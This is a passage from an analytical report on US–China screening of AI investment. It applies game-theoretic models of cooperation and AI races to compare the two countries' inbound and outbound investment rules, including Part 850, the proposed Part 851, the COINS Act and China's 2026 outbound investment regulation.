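Until someone makes another mistake, each government gets 5 and 0 in alternate years, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. That mistake can restore cooperation or lead both sides to retaliate every year. If mistakes are rare but never stop, the two governments spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of choices and average 2.25, the same as if they chose by tossing coins.

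The repair is to let some breaches pass, and the payoffs determine how many. If a government forgives with probability *f*, a rival that cheats once gains 2 in that year. The next year it meets retaliation with probability 1 − *f*, which costs it 3. Cheating doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − *f*) ≥ 2, so *f* can be as high as one third. (That ignores the weight on the future. At a weight of 0.8, *f* can be only about one sixth.)

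If both governments forgive one time in three, a feud has a one-in-three chance of ending each year and lasts two acts of retaliation on average. If only one of them forgives, the feud still ends but takes about twice as long. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves in general that two players with suitably generous strategies always return to mutual cooperation, unlike two players using tit-for-tat.

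Generosity also did well in a simulation by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, which *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) summarises. They started with 99 random strategies and added one close to tit-for-tat. A generous version of tit-for-tat eventually drove out all the others. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, 2013) studied players who move in turn, as governments usually do, and also found that forgiveness keeps cooperation stable despite mistakes and cheats.

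Each side can easily misread the other's screening decisions. When the Treasury fined a company $200,000 over an unreported Chinese investment, it was enforcing an existing rule, but officials in Beijing could see the fine as a new move. China's published decision on Manus gave no details, so American officials had to guess whether it was a precedent, a one-off or a reply to something. Restrictions also take months to draft, so one written in response to a provocation may come out after the other side has returned to restraint, and then it looks unprovoked.

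Forgiveness here could mean not responding to an ambiguous enforcement case, or asking about it first. Asking is better because it reduces the number of mistakes, while not responding only limits their damage. But *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a player might occasionally breach on purpose and pass it off as an error to gain the extra payoff. A government known to forgive more than a third of breaches invites this.

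When AI looks decisive, a bargain needs long punishments, which also make misunderstandings more damaging. If cheating yields 11, the cheat gains 8 and loses only 3 in one year of retaliation, so even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter. The two governments would need to threaten several years of broken limits before returning to the bargain. At a weight of 0.9, two years are enough when the prize is 5, but six are needed when it is 11. A misread move would then also lead to six years of broken limits.

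### Promises that a shift in power undoes

So far, each government's strength has been treated as constant from year to year. In a technology race it may change, and a fair deal can then fail even if both sides understand it perfectly.

Suppose that winning an AI race is worth 100 and racing costs each side 10. The laggard has a 40% chance of winning, so racing is worth 30 to the laggard and 50 to the leader. If the laggard stays out, the leader gets the whole 100. If the leader pays the laggard 35 to stay out, both do better than by racing, with 65 for the leader and 35 for the laggard.

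Now suppose the leader promises to pay 7 a year for five years. After one year out of the race, the laggard's chance of catching up has fallen to 10% and racing is worth nothing to it, so the leader no longer has any reason to pay. The laggard foresees this, expects to collect only 7, and races at once. Paying all 35 on the first day doesn't help either, because the laggard can take the money and race.

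Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose compensating the laggard with technology instead. In their model, two states do research, and some discoveries cause accidents that hurt both. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, and in return the laggard does no research. The gap between them stays constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons gave up seeking them and got help with civilian nuclear power. They also count refraining from export controls as sharing.

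The bargain lasts only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large, however. In one of their examples, both sides keep the bargain when the gap is two discoveries. At one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. The leader therefore abandons the bargain if a restriction widens the gap from two to three, and the laggard abandons it if it develops substitutes and closes the gap to one.

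Applied to AI, this bargain would require China, as the laggard, to give up its pursuit of the most powerful technology, and Chinese leaders have shown no sign of accepting that. The bargain is more plausible for a narrow technology that both governments regard as dangerous.

Shifting power also creates a reason to act early. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Fearon's argument that a state may attack a rival to prevent a technology from changing the balance of power. Export controls and investment bans are much milder than an attack, but the same reasoning applies. If American officials think that Chinese chips will be good enough to replace imports in five years, restrictions are most effective now, and the officials can't credibly promise not to use them while they still work. Chinese officials who expect tighter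 rules have a similar reason to stockpile and build substitutes before the rules arrive. This can happen even if neither government misjudges the other.

### Trade as a hostage

Dependence can hold a bargain together because it gives each side something to lose. With the prize of 11, the weight has to be at least 0.8. If each country also gains 3 a year from trade and investment, which stop as soon as either breaks the limits, the cheat loses that gain in the same year. Keeping the limits is then worth 6 a year, and the condition becomes 6 ≥ 11 − 10*w*, so a weight of 0.5 is enough.

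Cutting trade leaves each government with less to lose by breaking the bargain. If the two countries reduce trade in steps of 1, the weight required to sustain the bargain rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.8. A government with a weight of 0.75 would keep the bargain through the first two cuts and abandon it after the third. Officials could reasonably conclude from the first two cuts that decoupling was harmless.

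The same is true of a threat that a government carries out. While China can still buy advanced chips, the prospect of losing them gives it a reason to behave. Once the chips are gone and Chinese companies have found other suppliers, China has less to lose. A control works best as leverage if it is easy to reverse and the other side hasn't already paid to replace what it lost.

This argument and the last section's claim that a more self-sufficient China would be calmer are both right, though they seem to conflict. Self-sufficiency reduces both the harm a country suffers when its rival cheats and the punishment it can expect for cheating, so it helps if the main problem is fear and hurts if the main problem is temptation. Dependence can also be one-sided. If only China depends on the trade, the threat of losing it restrains China but not the United States, and Chinese officials have a strong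 reason to end their dependence.

China can replace American investment more easily than American chips, so a US ban on investing in Chinese AI companies gives up less leverage than a ban on selling them chips. But American shareholders in Chinese companies have assets that the Chinese government could seize or freeze, and they have a reason to lobby against escalation. A forced sale removes both the assets at risk and the reason to lobby.

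### Three models of a race

Repeated games have no finishing line. Race models do, and they ask how much safety competitors give up in order to reach it first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its project succeeds 70% of the time and ends in disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

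When everyone's capability is public, the laggard's temptation to overtake limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader has a lead of *d* and a safety level of *s*, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. It accepts defeat as long as *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety of *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.8, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety of 0.5. If the lead falls to 0.2, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

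In *Racing to the Precipice*, more information about the teams' capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. Teams that know their capabilities are close cut corners on safety. But when enmity is lower and safety matters more to the outcome than capability, public information can be safer than private information.

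The highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number they call decisiveness. A small lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 77% at 6 and 98% at 20. Greater decisiveness makes cutting corners more tempting and usually makes the race more dangerous.

They also find that the effect of information depends on decisiveness. In their main illustration, public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. When luck matters a lot, competitors that can see each other's position have little reason to take risks. But when a tiny lead decides the race, seeing that a rival is close sets off a race to the bottom.

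Their historical example of the danger of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. The boast was supposed to discourage the Americans, but without proof it only frightened them. The example fits the model, but they picked it, and a country that believes it is behind may build more missiles for many reasons.

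*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy a powerful version it barely understands, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. A narrower gap between the states is sometimes safer in this model, because a laggard that has caught up can match its rival without gambling on the powerful version. A laggard that is still behind will gamble if it hates losing and its technology is good enough to win with some luck. The paper compares this laggard to a runner who cuts corners because he is too far back to win honestly and too close to give up.

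*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that fear of falling behind also led players in a simplified race to make unsafe choices.

If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger comes later if it catches up. The risk is therefore greatest at an intermediate technology gap for bitter rivals and at no gap for milder ones. In the model, making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can also increase the total risk, because states then deploy it when they would otherwise have held back. In one example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if each use has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, and they become more careful at higher risks.

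### What screening does to a race

Screening can widen the gap in a technology race by denying money and knowledge to the side that is behind, or narrow it by spurring that side to find substitutes. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that American controls may have made open models, which users can run and adapt on their own, more valuable to China. Screening can also reduce what each side knows about the other, since investors sit on boards, read accounts and talk to engineers.

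| What screening does | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widens the gap | Safer | Safer if both sides can see the gap; if not, the laggard may cut corners | Safer if the laggard gives up; more dangerous if it is bitter and still has a chance |
| Narrows the gap | More dangerous | More dangerous when both can see it, above all in a decisive race | Safer between bitter rivals if the laggard was capable; otherwise more dangerous |
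| Reduces information | Safer between bitter rivals; may be more dangerous between milder ones | Safer if the race is very decisive; otherwise more dangerous | Not covered, since each state always sees the other's level |

Screening may also increase enmity, which makes outcomes worse in all three models. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety is the lead divided by enmity, so a restriction makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Starting from a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, a restriction that raises the lead by 10% and enmity by 20% lowers safety from 0.50 to about 0.46. Nobody can measure enmity in this sense, so the result is less useful as a forecast than as a warning against restrictions that anger China a lot but barely slow it.

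Stafford and colleagues see the danger in a restriction that is strong enough to stop a capable rival from catching up but too weak to make it give up. They note that other countries might make a race safer by helping either the laggard or the leader, but warn against reading too much into this, since reducing enmity may work better than changing the gap between the two.

The effect of screening on information depends on how the rules are designed. From the notices that investors file under Part 850, the US government learns things about companies in China that it would otherwise miss. The ban proposed in 2026 would end most of those notices for AI. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, that loss is harmful in the early, uncertain stages of a technology but may be helpful near the end of the race. They expect a race to become more decisive as research progresses, so a rule that is a mistake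 at first could become sensible later. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon's essay, also thinks that uncertainty about a rival's progress is the main danger, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be more stable than a slow, secret one.

### A choice between racing and pausing

In the three race models, competitors adjust their level of safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives each of two states a simpler choice between racing towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful work) and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The key number is *C*, the harm from losing control of the AI relative to the benefit of winning safely.

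The formulas show how a wider gap can help or hurt. When the winner takes everything, there is little doubt the technology can be built, and the two states are evenly matched, the result depends on *C*. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, so the result also depends on trust.

The gap could also be so wide that the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice. If *C* is 2, the leader then pauses but the laggard races, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Two equal states could have kept a pause at that value of *C*, so a restriction that created the gap would have ended the pause. If *C* is 4, both states pause without needing to trust each other, and the wider gap makes the pause easier to keep. Whether screening makes a pause easier therefore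 depends on how much both governments fear losing control of the technology.

Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the paper concludes that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Anyone can check the algebra, but the evidence that governments' fears are rising is weaker, consisting mainly of open letters, American opinion polls, and summits and institutes from 2023 and 2024. None of it shows how Chinese leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing to the United States.

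### What the models leave out

All these results assume that the analyst knows the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that the usual description of the race gets them wrong. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it risks a great-power war and the loss of control over the AI, so a state that wants to survive should prefer mutual restraint to winning. The race is then a stag hunt, in which trust is enough to sustain restraint without threats of retaliation. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, also disputes the usual description.

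*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it doesn't. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation. Disagreement about whether countries will race is therefore about facts, such as how dangerous the technology is and how long a lead lasts, and further modeling won't settle it.

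It is unclear whether the United States and China are in the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence before the United States. If China mostly wants useful AI in its factories and its army, then the race models describe American fears better than Chinese plans, and the repeated game is the better guide because it has no finish line.

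The disaster in these models is also a shared one, such as an accident or an AI that escapes control. Many officials who favour screening worry instead about a stronger Chinese military. To them, a wider gap is a benefit in itself, so a model that counts only shared disasters leaves out their reason for the policy.

Treating a country as one player is a major simplification. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians seek re-election every few years, which can reward choices that hurt the country over a longer period. China doesn't act as one player either, since one ministry announces countermeasures and a different office reviews foreign investment. A rival may mistake two uncoordinated decisions for one planned escalation and begin tit-for-tat retaliation over a misunderstanding that no single official could have prevented.

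Companies have their own reasons to race, but most of the models leave companies out or assume, as Abraham and colleagues do, that governments steer them. Adding competitors can make disaster much more likely. With enmity at its maximum and capabilities between 0 and 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues for public information gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. If American companies are already cutting corners to beat each other, a bigger national lead over China may do little for safety. But companies can also help to enforce a bargain. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon and Kreps, propose a cartel of leading states and firms that would keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI. They think companies would join for access to government contracts and profitable markets.

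Third countries can weaken a restriction by replacing the investment it blocks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. If a Gulf fund replaces the American money that a Chinese start-up loses, the gap hardly changes, but enmity may still rise and American investors lose access to information about the company. Such a restriction has most of the harms in these models and few of the benefits. To widen the gap, the United States therefore needs allies to adopt similar rules, but their governments have their own trade with China to protect.

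## What the rules on each side say, and how they have widened since 2018

In the formal models, a government reacts to how broad its rival's restrictions are and when they appear. Legal texts record both, and earlier drafts and work plans help show when a government decided to write a rule. It often made that decision years before the rule appeared, and sometimes before the foreign action the rule seems to be a response to.

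### Foreign money coming in

In August 2018 the US Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which gave CFIUS its power over minority stakes. The law applies to investors from every country, but Congress had China particularly in mind. It ordered the Commerce Department to report every two years on Chinese investment in the United States and on how far that investment followed Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to lead in advanced manufacturing. FIRRMA was therefore partly a response to China's industrial policy, but not to its screening of American investors.

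China's current inbound Measures came into force on January 18, 2021, nearly two and a half years after FIRRMA. Earlier Chinese texts make it unlikely that the Measures were a reply to FIRRMA, although both cover minority investors who gain influence over a company's technology. Under a 2011 State Council notice on foreign takeovers, reviewers considered whether the buyer would gain control over a company's decisions, finances, staff or technology. *中华人民共和国外国投资法（草案征求意见稿）* (2015), a draft foreign investment law released for public comment, already had a chapter on national security review. The main addition in the Measures was the review of new businesses and factories as well as takeovers. FIRRMA may have led Chinese officials to act sooner, and it gave them a precedent to cite.

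MOFCOM's *外商投资安全审查办法* (2020), the Chinese text of the Measures, lists sensitive civilian fields from farm products and energy to finance and culture, ending with "other important fields". The list does not name AI, but officials can classify an AI developer as "key technology" or "important information technology", so they can tighten their handling of AI deals without publishing anything. CFIUS has similar freedom over deals inside the United States. The American outbound rules, however, use detailed definitions, and the Treasury has to publish every change to them. Partly for this reason, a count of new rules will show more widening on the American side.

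The approval plan that Bloomberg reported in April 2026 would close the gap that the Measures leave for passive stakes, at least for American investment in leading AI start-ups. It would mirror the American outbound rules more closely than any other Chinese restriction, because both governments would control the same purchases, one through the buyer and the other through the seller. But Bloomberg reported that officials were still considering the plan, so there are no definitions or exceptions to compare with Part 850.

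### American money going out

Congress nearly regulated outbound deals in 2018 as well. An early version of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review some arrangements, such as joint ventures, in which American companies passed technology to foreign partners. Companies objected, and Congress left the problem to export controls. WireScreen's *The COINS Act and the New Era of Outbound Investment Controls*, a data vendor's blog post, traces proposals for a "reverse CFIUS" back about a decade, well before China's 2026 restrictions.

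In August 2023, President Biden issued an executive order declaring a national emergency over countries that develop sensitive technology for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber purposes. It named China, with Hong Kong and Macau, as the country of concern. The US Treasury Department asked for comments within days, but its rules for semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, Part 850, took effect on January 2, 2025, nearly seventeen months after the order. A Chinese measure from 2024 would therefore come after the order but before any American investor had to give up a deal, and Chinese officials could have been reacting to the order, to the draft rules or to neither.

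The COINS Act of December 18, 2025 made the programme harder to remove. Biden's order rested on an emergency that a later president could end alone, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute. The Treasury still sets the technical limits, so American negotiators could offer China narrower limits, but they could not offer to abolish the programme.

The act also widens it by adding high-performance computing and hypersonic systems (missiles and aircraft that fly at more than five times the speed of sound) to the three existing sectors. The law firm Pillsbury says the act also lets the Treasury add technologies that enable "military, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities". Few digital technologies would clearly fall outside that phrase, although Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) says the Treasury must invite public comment before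 adding one. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* lists further changes, including a process for finding deals that investors failed to report.

The act's list of countries now includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The programme is still mainly about China, because sanctions already stopped Americans from investing in the first four, as Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* explains. That could change for Russia. The Associated Press reported on ABC News that Trump waived sanctions on Russia days before the Treasury's proposal, after a diesel deal with Vladimir Putin.

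Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (January 2026) predicted that the added sectors would have no material effect, because other rules already limited foreign investment in China's core defence industries. Then on October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed Part 851, which goes much further than Congress had required.

The proposed flat ban on investing in Chinese AI developers applies to what the Treasury calls "super intelligence systems", using Trump's favoured term. Rhodium Group reads this category as covering agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. It is unrelated to the superhuman AI of the race models. If an American fund wanted to buy 5% of a Chinese maker of warehouse robots, Part 850 might require it to file a notice, though the Treasury never defined what counted as AI for controlling robots.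 The proposal would bar the investment.

The Treasury also proposed to ban investment in much of Chinese biotechnology. Rhodium had expected the Treasury to start by only requiring investors to report deals, so that it could learn about the industry. According to WilmerHale, the ban would cover companies that engineer biological systems to make medicines or biofuels, and makers of brain–computer interfaces. In semiconductors, the ban would extend to high-bandwidth memory and optical parts for AI data centres, and investors would have to report deals with companies that make almost any other chip.

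Two smaller provisions would also widen the programme. A deal that would otherwise need only a notice would become illegal if the company, or any affiliate or subsidiary, is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies or a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies. This should matter mostly for chips, since the proposal already forbids investment in AI developers. The second provision would require American executives at foreign funds to notify the Treasury personally of any reportable deal they knowingly direct. Under Part 850, such executives only had to stay out of deals that would have been illegal for an American fund.

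The rule would apply only to deals above $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including purchases of listed shares.

The COINS Act left the technical limits to the Treasury, which could have kept notices for weaker AI systems, so the act's deadline does not explain why the rule is so broad. Rhodium attributes the breadth to AI advancing too fast for any single benchmark to pick out the advanced models. That is plausible, since a limit on training computation misses a model that reaches the same ability with less. Easier enforcement may be another reason, because a flat ban would spare officials from checking start-ups' computing figures. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told the Associated Press that he expected the changes to put "more teeth" behind the programme.

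Officials describe the restrictions as defensive. Congress said they were necessary because some American investments help adversaries to modernise their armies, run surveillance states and abuse human rights. Newsroom America's *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a copy of the Treasury's press release, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "putting America's national security first". Rhodium thinks the Treasury also worries that European drug companies could buy Chinese inventions that American companies could not. Rhodium expects the administration to press trading partners to adopt matching rules.

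### Chinese money, technology and people going out

China regulated outbound investment before the United States did. NDRC's *Measures for the Administration of Overseas Investment of Enterprises* (2017) took effect in March 2018, five months before FIRRMA and more than five years before Biden's order. Companies had to get approval for sensitive projects abroad and file a record of many others. National security was one of the stated aims, but capital flight was also a pressing concern at the time. CMA (2026), a Hong Kong manufacturers' association, notes that net errors and omissions in China's balance of payments have been negative in most years since 2015, which suggests that money has been leaving through unreported channels.

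In 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a 34-article regulation on outbound investment that ranks above the ministries' rules. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes it as a single instrument that replaces scattered rules from three agencies, and as the outbound counterpart of the Foreign Investment Law. Charltons, a Hong Kong law firm, says in *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) that the ministries' rules continue under the regulation. The NDRC reissued its own rules in October, which showed that Charltons was right. Charltons also sees a marked shift towards security.

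The main sign of that shift is a security review for outbound investment. Under the regulation, officials can examine an investment abroad, and any later sale or transfer of the assets, if it may affect national security. The government describes this as improving the review system, while three lawyers who compared the regulation with the older rules go slightly further and count it among the substantive breakthroughs (兰, 王 and 解, 2026, *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读*).

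The power over later sales matters most for AI companies. Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that officials may review deals and reorganisations entirely outside China, wherever the companies are registered. The firm doubts that Chinese technology companies can keep moving their structure, staff and assets abroad to raise foreign capital or prepare a sale, a practice known as "offshore washing". Zhong Lun's *从「出海经营」到「全球治理」* (2026) adds that the government can bar violators of the regulation from investing abroad for up to three years.

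China's outbound investment rules also define investment broadly. In Sinocism's bilingual *State Council Regulations on Outbound Investment*, the term covers financing and guarantees that give rights over a foreign business, and investors include individual residents as well as companies. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) concludes that the regulation gives the state "tremendous power" over every kind of outbound investor.

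The NDRC's new measures, in force since December 1, 2026, leave ordinary outbound investment fairly free, and China restricts AI investment mostly through its export rules and security review. According to Global Times' *China's revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026), investors need approval for projects in sensitive places, such as conflict zones, and in sensitive sectors. The examples of sensitive sectors include weapons and cross-border water resources but not AI. For other direct investments, investors only file a record. A Shanghai AI company that wanted to spend $20 million on an office in Singapore would normally file with its local government. It might still need an export licence if its engineers took controlled technology with them, and any later sale could face a security review.

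Analysts quoted by Global Times, a state-run newspaper, rejected the charge that China was building an "economic fortress" to lock capital and technology inside. They have a point about capital, since outbound investment rose from $158.3 billion in 2017 to $213.6 billion in 2025, although those figures predate the new rules. Their case is much weaker on technology, because stopping unauthorised transfers is a stated aim of the State Council's regulation.

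The NDRC measures also require Chinese investors to report certain demands that foreign governments make of them. *护航对外投资高质量发展，新办法12月1日起施行* (刘, 2026) relays the NDRC's explanation that some countries have required Chinese investors to hand over technology or data, or to dispose of shares and assets. Investors must now also report on their investments every year, and for a few large projects that bear on China's diplomatic relations, they must tell the government at the preparatory stage. The measures also place duties on law firms and other advisers. The United States collects information in a similar way, through the notices that American investors file, but those notices cover Chinese companies rather than the actions of foreign governments.

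### Powers to retaliate

The State Council's regulation gives the government three powers against foreign restrictions. Xinhua's *司法部、国家发展改革委、商务部负责人就《国务院关于对外投资的规定》答记者问* (2026), an official question-and-answer text, sets them out:

- When a foreign country puts up trade-related barriers to investment, MOFCOM can investigate. The government can then change its investment policy towards that country and restrict trade in goods or technology.
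- When a foreign country or international organisation imposes discriminatory limits on investment or business, the government can take "corresponding measures". It can also use the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law against people and organisations that helped to design or carry out the limits.
- When a foreign company or person breaks off normal dealings or discriminates in a way that unreasonably harms Chinese investors abroad, officials can stop it from investing or doing business in China, or from entering the country.

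The officials called these measures protective and defensive, but a company caught between two governments might disagree. As worded, the measures could expose a European supplier to penalties in China if it stopped selling to a Chinese-owned factory because its own government told it to.

Much of the regulation was already in Chinese law. Article 40 of the 2019 Foreign Investment Law uses nearly the same words to let the government take corresponding measures against countries that discriminate in investment. MOFCOM has had a procedure for investigating foreign trade barriers since the 2000s. It resembles the Section 301 procedure, which the United States used to investigate Chinese technology practices before imposing tariffs in 2018. The regulation gathers such powers in one place, ties them to outbound investment and includes individuals among the possible targets.

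In the models, a credible threat of punishment helps sustain a bargain, and these clauses let China arrange punishment more quickly. They also make it easier for China to punish a move that the other side did not intend as a breach. The official account does not define "discriminatory", so foreign officials cannot know in advance which of their rules would count. But the powers are discretionary, so the Chinese government can also choose not to act against a foreign measure.

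### The two systems side by side

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Reviews foreign investors; restricts Americans' investments in China and a few other countries | Reviews foreign investors; restricts Chinese capital, technology and staff going abroad; reportedly considered requiring approval for US money in leading AI start-ups |
| AI coverage | Inbound: mainly through critical technology and personal data. Outbound: by use and training computation now, and every developer of any AI system under the proposal | Inbound: AI not named, but officials can treat it as key technology. Outbound: through technology export rules and the security review |
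| Reach abroad | Foreign-registered companies under Chinese control; Americans who direct deals at foreign funds | Deals and reorganisations outside China that may affect Chinese security, wherever the companies are registered |
| Retaliation clauses | None in the investment rules; the government uses separate trade and sanctions laws | Three in the July 2026 regulation, aimed at countries, organisations and individuals |
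| Transparency | Drafts open to public comment; detailed definitions and worked examples; confidential filings | Published rules and official explanations; important terms undefined; few published decisions |

The United States and China have very similar rules on inbound investment, but their outbound rules have different aims. The United States is trying to keep American help from China, while China is trying to keep its know-how from the United States. If both governments succeed, an AI company in China will keep its engineers but lose its American investors.

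The difference in transparency also affects how each side judges the other. The Treasury has answered more than 50 frequently asked questions about its programme and publishes the comments companies send in. For the State Council's regulation, the Ministry of Justice consulted more than 100 official bodies in three rounds, and the drafters also heard from companies, lawyers and academics. The official account does not mention a public comment period. A Chinese analyst can therefore see the details of an American rule months ahead, while an American analyst may first see a Chinese rule after the government has adopted it. This makes Chinese moves more likely to look like sudden replies, even when officials have worked on them for years.

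### Copies, replies and coincidences

Strict reciprocity would mean that one government adopted a rule because of the other's, and that the two rules were of roughly the same kind and weight. There is some evidence of borrowing, since Chinese officials said in the official question-and-answer text that the provisions protecting investors drew on the laws of major economies and common international practice. According to the AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's commentary *The Geopolitics of Capital and China's Outbound Investment Overhaul* (2026), however, China, the United States, the European Union and Japan adopted similar controls in response to geopolitical fragmentation "rather than imitation". Both can be true, because a government that decides to control outbound investment for its own reasons may still borrow foreign wording.

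The strongest evidence that China is responding to foreign restrictions is in its retaliation clauses and reporting duties, since officials give those restrictions as the reason for them. But *New rules to protect overseas investments* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, cited the Dutch government's takeover of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and a Panamanian court ruling against a Hong Kong company that ran two ports on the canal. Neither case involved American rules on outbound investment. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that studies trade controls, also mentioned Nexperia, along with Meta's bid for Manus. Chinese leaders may see American pressure behind events in Panama or the Netherlands, but a two-player tit-for-tat model still does not fit a regulation that responds partly to third countries well.

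The regulation also did not begin as a reply to any of these events. The State Council's legislative plan for 2025, published months before the Dutch move against Nexperia, already called for outbound investment legislation. The cabinet approved the finished text on April 17, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026), ten days before the order against the Manus deal. Drafters could still have added or sharpened individual clauses late in the process. The plan also came after Part 850 took effect, so American policy may have been one of the reasons for it, although officials explaining the background cited only geopolitical risk and the weakness of rules issued by separate ministries.

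The NDRC's new measures and the Treasury's proposal came out on the same day, October 22, 2026. *《对外投资管理办法》发布 自12月1日起施行* (魏 and 何, 2026) reported the Chinese measures at 17:35 Beijing time (5:35 a.m. in Washington), hours before the American announcement. The measures therefore could not have been a reply to the contents of the proposal, but they could have been a reply to the American programme, because Beijing had known of the Treasury's deadline since December 2025.

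Both governments were responding to the same companies, which is the clearest link between the two systems. Rhodium reports that the Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an investment by Benchmark Capital, a California venture firm, in Manus after the start-up moved to Singapore, and proposed broader tests of Chinese control. Chinese officials saw companies like Manus take their engineers and technology abroad, and they gained the power to review offshore deals. Neither change depended on the other, but together they mean that an AI founder who leaves China to attract American investors may now find that China can stop the sale and the United States can forbid the investment. This gives founders more reason to stay in China and raise money there, which suits Beijing and leaves Washington knowing less about them.

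Domestic politics explains much of the rest. The House Select Committee on China pushed for the COINS Act, which forced the Treasury to review a programme that the Trump administration had inherited from Biden. The Chinese government wanted to control unreported capital flows, bring individuals under the rules and resolve overlaps between ministries. It would have had those aims without any rivalry over AI, and a friendlier American policy would probably not have removed them.

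MOFCOM replied to the Treasury on October 24. Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the proposal discriminatory, accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and warned that the rules would hurt American companies too. Business leaders quoted by People's Daily Online added that the curbs would not make China less attractive to investors. If they believe that, they should see little harm to China and little reason for strong retaliation.

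The ministry replied that the proposal ran counter to the consensus between the two presidents, in effect accusing the United States of breaking the truce. Rhodium reads the proposal as a sign that technology competition limits how much Trump will trade away in any deal with China. The two governments may therefore disagree about whether the truce covers investment rules, and each could believe that it was honoring the truce while the other broke it.

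MOFCOM's words, "discriminatory" and "corresponding measures", match the terms of the July regulation, but they are also stock phrases in Chinese diplomacy, so the match may mean nothing. It is also debatable whether the regulation applies. Its clause on discriminatory limits refers to investment and business generally, which could include an American ban on investing in China. But officials presented the clause as protection for Chinese investors abroad, and the Treasury's rule restricts Americans. If MOFCOM invoked the clause after the final rule, it would be claiming a power to punish the United States for limiting its own citizens' investments, and American officials and fund managers who helped carry out the rule could become targets.

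## The record of chip controls and retaliation since 2018

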